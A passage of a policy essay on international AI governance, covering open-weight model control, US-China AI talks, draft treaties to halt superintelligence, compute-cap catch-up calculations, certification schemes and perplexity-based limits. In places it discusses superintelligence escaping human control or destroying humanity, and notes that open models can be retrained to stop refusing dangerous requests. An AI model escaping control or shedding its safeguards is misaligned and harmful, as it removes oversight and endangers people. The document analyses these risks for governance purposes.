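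Several things could explain the difference. A developer can combine several sites, rent computing power abroad or use smuggled chips. It can also learn from others' published methods and train its own model on a stronger model's answers. So a government should not assume that a rival far behind in hardware has models that are equally far behind.

When a company keeps a model on its own servers, users can query it but never hold a copy, so the company can block a user, add a safeguard or switch the model off. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release. The suspension worked because access ran through one company that had to obey American law.

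An open-weight model is a set of files. Once people have downloaded them, each copy works without contact with the developer, who cannot see how it is used or force an update. A website that hosts the model can delete its own copy, but not those on private computers. The developer can change the licence, though this restrains only people who respect licences. Users can also train the model further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Large models still need expensive chips to run, which limits who can use them at scale, but running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The copies would remain even if the developer later joined an agreement and followed every rule.

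The lag between the leading models and the open ones therefore gives others time to prepare. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and the company restricted access to the model in 2026. If an open-weight model with the same ability appeared eight months later, software makers would have eight months to repair the flaws before anyone could search for them without restriction. The concern is not only American, since China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework also recognises that people could misuse open models, according to Zhang and colleagues.

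### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. According to China's account, cited in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree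 on human control of military SI* (2026).

The points the two governments have reported include no limit on what companies may train, no inspections and no penalty. Without a text, neither government can show that the other has broken its word, and other states have nothing to join. The EU renewed its push for a global AI pact in November, after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress, and is working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to Uuk.

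Before these talks, Leicht argued in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that a broad agreement ahead of a crisis was almost impossible, because the United States needed little from other countries on AI and both powers would have to open closely guarded models to inspectors. Leicht expected narrow deals in response to particular events. The 2026 talks fit that prediction fairly well, since they involved two countries, produced no general rules and followed a series of alarming incidents. An incident channel is also among the easiest things to agree on, because neither government has to let the other examine its models.

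## Arguments by analogy: whether an AI agreement must cover every developer

The American and Chinese governments have not agreed on any limits for AI developers, so only people drafting proposals are still working on who must accept them. These drafters borrow heavily from earlier treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for instance, used principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention to propose a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development. But the drafters disagree about what to do if a developer refuses to accept limits.

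### A draft treaty meant to reach everyone

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for covering every developer. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for a halt. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and argue that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe. If so, a careful country gains little from restraint while a careless one carries on. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

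On this view, a record like the NPT's would not be good enough for AI. The treaty may have kept the number of nuclear states down, and the world has so far survived the four that are outside it. But Scher and colleagues compare the danger of a single superintelligence, built by any outsider, to that of a mass nuclear exchange, which would make AI an extreme case of a weakest-link risk.

The draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps developers count to measure training compute. This limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored data centre.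 The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council in which each has a veto.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a non-party. They would also need permission to sell it other advanced chips, which the draft defines as anything made with a 28-nanometre process or better. That includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so the penalty could extend far beyond AI, like Nordhaus's tariff on all goods. A non-party could still rent computing power in a member's monitored data centre, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could withdraw that access too.

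If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, normally only after sanctions and diplomacy had failed. Members would promise not to retaliate against each other for such attacks. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The others could still attack it afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence.

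The draft is therefore meant to stop every developer without every government's consent. This requires the United States and China to agree, most other states to follow, and the rest to be too weak to resist.

Joining would remove most of the penalty, which is not true of the current American chip controls. A new member could buy AI chips fairly easily, but chip-making equipment only if the United States and China both agreed. The drafters worry that a state might join, build its own chip industry and then leave, the problem the NPT's withdrawal clause created for reactors.

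Scher and colleagues acknowledge that years of sanctions did not make North Korea give up its bomb, but they reply that AI chips have a much narrower supply chain than nuclear weapons. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to produce them. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. A country can start a nuclear weapons programme with its own uranium ore, but no country outside the agreement could make competitive AI chips alone in the near future. This reply is strongest if China is a member, because China is the country closest to having its own supply chain.

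The use of force is harder to defend. A nuclear-armed outsider such as Russia or India would not have agreed to accept an attack on its data centres, and it could threaten a response that no member would risk. Members can also lose track of a programme after attacking it, as happened in Iran. Scher and colleagues reply that members could probably shut down a data centre with little harm to people nearby, and that the size and power use of a large one make it hard to hide. They think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect great difficulty below 100. Force might therefore work against a large project in a weak state, but it would be of little use against a small project or a strong state.

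The draft would also let its two leading members, the United States and China, each veto a challenge inspection of its own sites, because such inspections need the council's unanimous approval. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no single state can block one. For verification, the draft relies mainly on permanent monitoring of declared data centres and on each country's spies, which may be the most that either government would accept.

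### An agreement among the leaders

If a treaty requires everyone to join, the last holdout has enormous bargaining power. A few leading states could reach an agreement sooner, and Baker imagines them requiring an independent auditor to approve high-risk training runs in advance. Developers who cut corners on safety in those countries could then no longer outpace responsible ones. States outside the agreement would have to be "sufficiently cautious, behind, deterred, or otherwise blocked" from harmful development.

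Any one of these conditions is enough for a given outsider, so this standard is easier to meet than universal membership. The nuclear cases suggest how each condition might work. Sweden could be cautious once a treaty bound West Germany, and Libya was too far behind for its programme to matter much. American threats deterred South Korea, and the suppliers partly blocked India. But none of the conditions is permanent. A new government may be less cautious than the last, and the suppliers made an exception for India in 2008.

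Finke assumes that the NATO states and China sign a limit on training compute, but that some states with much less computing power do not. Finke considers this assumption pessimistic and expects the signatories to press the others to join, but wants an agreement that would survive even if those states stayed out.

Scher's team and Finke propose almost opposite responses to an outsider that catches up. Finke would let a member leave after four months' notice. The figure is based on a scenario in which an outsider that had been far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free to train larger models by the time the outsider was ready. Under the draft treaty by Scher's team, members would be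 expected to stay and stop the outsider.

Under Finke's rule, one outsider could end everyone's restraint by building one data centre. If superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it, members that responded to a reckless developer by building it too would add to the danger. Finke argues that states need some freedom to change their minds, because a government that cannot withdraw is more likely to break the agreement, and some would refuse to sign it. Finke also assumes that members can neither prevent nor predict an outsider's growth in computing power. If they could monitor chips well, they would have more warning and could accept a longer notice period.

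The choice between these rules depends on what the members fear. Governments that mainly fear a rival with better AI will want to be able to leave the agreement. Those that fear losing control of any superintelligence, including their own, have more reason to stay and act against the outsider.

### How much time a limit buys

An agreement among the leaders works only while the outsiders remain behind. How long that lasts depends on how quickly developers learn to do more with less computing power. Suppose that members cap training compute at C, and that an outsider can use 1% of that amount. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After t years, the outsider can do as much with its 0.01C as a developer could have done with 0.01C × 3^t when the cap began. It reaches the capability that the cap first allowed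 when

0.01 × 3^t = 1, or t = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

The draft treaty's thresholds fit this example, because its ban starts at 100 times the compute at which monitoring begins. A developer with 16 H100s can reach the monitoring threshold in about a week. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then in 4.2 years the same week of training would produce a model as capable as the largest the treaty now allows.

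The threefold estimate describes an earlier period, and progress has since sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in its index of AI capabilities became 90% faster in April 2024. It also reports a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on METR's benchmark, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete. These figures describe what the best models can do, and part of the gain came from greater spending, so they are not estimates of training efficiency. But if efficiency had accelerated by the same percentages, the yearly gain would now be about 4.7-fold (3^1.4) with a 40% acceleration, or about 8.1-fold (3^1.9) with a 90% acceleration.

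| Yearly gain in efficiency | Outsider has 10% of the cap | Outsider has 1% | Outsider has 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
| 3-fold (2024 estimate) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 4.7-fold | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 8.1-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |

With 1% of the cap, the outsider therefore needs roughly two to four years at the three higher rates. If it also doubles its computing power every year, the threefold annual rate becomes sixfold, and the wait falls from 4.2 years to 2.6. A single invention can have a similar effect. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, and another step of that size would cut the 4.2 years to 2.4.

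Even these numbers may overstate the delay. For an outsider with 7% of the cap, which is Horinger's share of the largest data centre's capacity, the formula gives a delay of 2.4 years at the threefold rate. Yet Chinese models trail American ones by only months, and the formula ignores shortcuts that may explain why the actual lag is shorter. An outsider could also match a member's open-weight model at once by downloading it.

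The members' own progress is also a problem. Suppose that superintelligence becomes possible at ten times the capability that the cap first allowed, measured in equivalent compute. At the threefold rate, the outsider would need 6.3 years to reach it, while members training at the full cap would take 2.1 years without breaking the limit. Under a fixed compute cap, the members would therefore become dangerous first. To prevent this, they would have to lower the cap every year or slow the research that makes training more efficient.

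Scher and colleagues would restrict that research, though they admit this is normally a bad idea. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress, so a limit on compute alone would leave most of it untouched. If a research ban reduced the yearly gain to 1.5-fold everywhere, the outsider with 1% of the cap would need 11.4 years. But the ban would also have to work on people the members do not govern. Scher and colleagues think that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading companies and that a few hundred are essential, which would make it possible to track many of them. Even so, an outsider would need to recruit only a small number.

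### Certification and access to markets

Some proposals are designed to give outsiders a reason to join. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries. To qualify, a country would have to adopt agreed minimum rules and show that it could enforce them on its companies. Certified countries would not export AI chips or models to uncertified countries, or import goods whose supply chains included AI from them. A small group of states could start the system and admit others later. The organisation would, on request, monitor companies for governments that lacked the staff to do so.

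Trager and colleagues model their proposal on the bodies that set standards for aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. It would demand less of a new member than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Trager and colleagues mention that a model trained with 10^24 operations might need a licence, whereas the draft treaty would ban training above that threshold.

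The proposal also addresses a weakness Barrett found in trade sanctions: governments dislike imposing penalties that hurt their own economies. Under a stricter version of the scheme, a country could keep its certificate only if its own law contained the trade restrictions. A government that wanted to keep trading with a friendly country outside the scheme would risk losing access to everyone else's market. Governments would enforce the restrictions by default and would have to act together to avoid doing so.

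Trager and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks. Governments would find this version harder to launch, and if a few important markets left, others might follow until little of it remained. The tipping-point model also predicts such a chain of departures, since each one reduces what the remaining members gain from staying.

A ban on goods made with uncertified AI would face the practical difficulty that defeated the ozone treaty's proposed ban on goods made with CFCs. A car designed with the help of an uncertified model would carry no trace of it. Certifying whole countries solves part of this problem, because customs officers then need to know only where a product comes from. But it doesn't help when a company in a certified country uses a foreign model over the internet or downloads its files. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export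 rules would have to develop further.

The reward for joining might also be smaller than it looks. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying AI chips but probably not sufficient, since governments also restrict chip exports for other reasons. If the United States kept denying China the best American chips after certification, China would gain access to markets for its AI products but still lack the chips, which it needs most.

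Their scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could meet every standard for its companies while a military laboratory trained models without restriction. They reply that private companies do most frontier development, that serious risks will probably appear there first, and that methods tested on companies could later help to control military projects. Starting with companies was reasonable in 2023, but it is less reassuring if limits on companies would lead governments to move the most dangerous work into their own laboratories.

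Market exclusion should therefore work best on countries whose AI companies want foreign customers, as South Korea's electronics makers did. It would have little effect on a state such as North Korea, which already trades with few countries.

### Whether governments have given up anything comparable

All these proposals assume that earlier treaties are a useful guide. A sceptic could object that no major power has permanently given up a military technology that it considered decisive and could not replace. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their bombs, and the major powers had substitutes for the chemical weapons and CFCs they gave up. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 without inspections, and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

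Advanced AI could help its owner with espionage, cyberattacks, weapons design and economic growth, and no other technology would do all of this. In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever of OpenAI argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would take something like worldwide surveillance, and that even this might fail. They reasoned that the benefits were very large and that the falling cost and growing number of builders would be very hard to reverse.

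The best counterexample is probably the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles to two sites each, and later to one. Neither had another way to shoot the missiles down. They accepted the limit because each expected the other to answer better defences with more missiles, which would leave both worse off. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. A sceptic can object that the defences of 1972 worked badly, so the two governments were giving up something of doubtful value, and that both kept their missiles.

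Scher and colleagues reply, more basically, that a superintelligence nobody can control is useless to its owner. A government with nuclear weapons can decide when to use them. If the first superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, a government loses nothing by giving it up, and a holdout that understood this would want to stop too. The comparison with nuclear weapons would then make an agreement look harder than it is.

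Much depends on what leaders believe. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Even a leader who accepted their example of a 10% risk of extinction might be tempted to proceed by the 90% chance of avoiding it, especially if a rival seemed about to do the same. Since nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, each step toward it may look like an ordinary military advantage.

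The sceptic's argument is therefore strong against a treaty that asks governments to give up AI they think they can control, but weaker against one that asks them to stop short of systems they expect to lose control of. Scher and colleagues say that earlier treaties show that a mechanism is politically and practically possible, but do not guarantee that it will work for AI.

### The four cases compared

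| | Ozone | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do members control something outsiders need? | Yes: export markets, and CFCs for countries that made none | Partly: fuel, equipment and protection | Little: some ingredients | Yes for now: chips and the machines that make them |
| Is there a substitute? | Yes, within a few years | Alliances, for some states | Other weapons, for strong armies | Existing and specialised models for many civilian uses; no clear military one |
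| Can others see a breach? | Yes, but it took years | Often, with inspectors and spies | Use more easily than hidden stocks | Large data centres, but not small ones or research |
| Can the world tolerate a few outsiders? | Yes, if they are small | So far, at some risk | Mostly | Disputed |
| Can others copy the activity? | Yes, with a factory | Designs yes, bomb material no | Yes, with ingredients and skill | Trained models, almost for free |

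The supply of chips is the strongest reason to think an AI agreement could control outsiders. Ozone treaty members could not stop India from making CFCs, and the nuclear suppliers could not stop Pakistan from assembling centrifuges from parts. An AI coalition that included the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would control nearly everything an outsider needs to train a large model. But this control would be temporary, because outsiders will need fewer chips as training becomes more efficient.

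AI differs most from the earlier cases in how easily it can be copied. Khan could copy centrifuge designs, but each of his customers still had to build a plant and spend years enriching uranium. Someone who steals or downloads a trained model has the finished product. Members therefore have to guard their own most capable models as well as watch outsiders, because a single theft could give an outsider everything the chip controls were meant to deny. None of the three treaties faced this problem on a similar scale.

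AI has better substitutes than the sceptic's argument suggests, at least for civilian use. The draft treaty would let people keep using today's models and would exempt activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology. A country that wanted AI mainly for its hospitals or factories would lose much less by joining than one that wanted military superiority, so the first country's α in the tipping-point model would be fairly low. As with CFCs, most countries could accept the substitutes and join, while a few stay out because they want something the substitutes cannot provide.

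Whether an AI agreement can work without covering every developer depends on how capable an AI must be before it could escape control, and on how likely a system that capable would be to do so. Nobody knows either. If the first such system is very likely to cause a catastrophe, an agreement that leaves one capable developer outside only postpones it. If each system poses a small risk, having fewer developers reduces the danger, and an agreement among the leading developers could remove most of it.

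The strongest cases for covering everyone and for starting with the leaders are therefore closer than they seem, since both begin with the United States and China and use chips to restrain the rest. They differ mainly over the later years, when outsiders catch up. By then the members would need to have made advanced AI safe, brought the outsiders into the agreement, or decided to use force.

### The limits OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing

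In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the American government to help build the tools that a slowdown in AI development would require.

In 2023, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman doubted that anyone could stop superintelligence. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposal resembles Finke's gradually rising cap more than the draft treaty's long halt.

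OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring the limit by perplexity. Developers first train a model to predict text, and its perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are, so a lower number is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on perplexity accounts for more efficient training. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred it for that reason but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

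Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The reply published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three faults with this one. It ignores many of a model's abilities, because developers add them after the first stage of training through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A company could also game the measure. Finally, a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

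Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, newer ones still improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same applies to the leading companies, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve their rate of improvement.

An outsider would then catch up fairly soon. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months. If American companies slowed to 52% of their previous speed and a Chinese developer outside the agreement did not slow down, it would gain 0.48 months on them every month and catch up in about 15 months. Given Ivanov's range of uncertainty, this could take anywhere from 11 to 28 months. The outsider might take longer if it depends on copying the leaders, because they would be producing less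 for it to copy.

In Kaplan's account of the OpenAI proposal, each company would adopt the common limits for itself and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The promise would bind only the company that made it, and a company that refused would lose no chips or customers. It could use the slowdown to overtake those that had agreed, and it could read the figures they published without publishing its own. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

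Kaplan's objections also make companies outside the agreement harder to assess. If perplexity is not enough, a fair limit has to account for later training, and other companies can learn little about that without access to the developer's records. A company that had joined could give inspectors this access, but an outsider would have no reason to.

Open-weight developers are a partial exception. When a company publishes the model from its first stage of training, anyone can run text through it and calculate its perplexity, as Ivanov did, whether or not the company has joined an agreement. DeepSeek could not hide that such a model had crossed the limit. But this check is possible only after release, when people would already have downloaded copies that nobody could recall.
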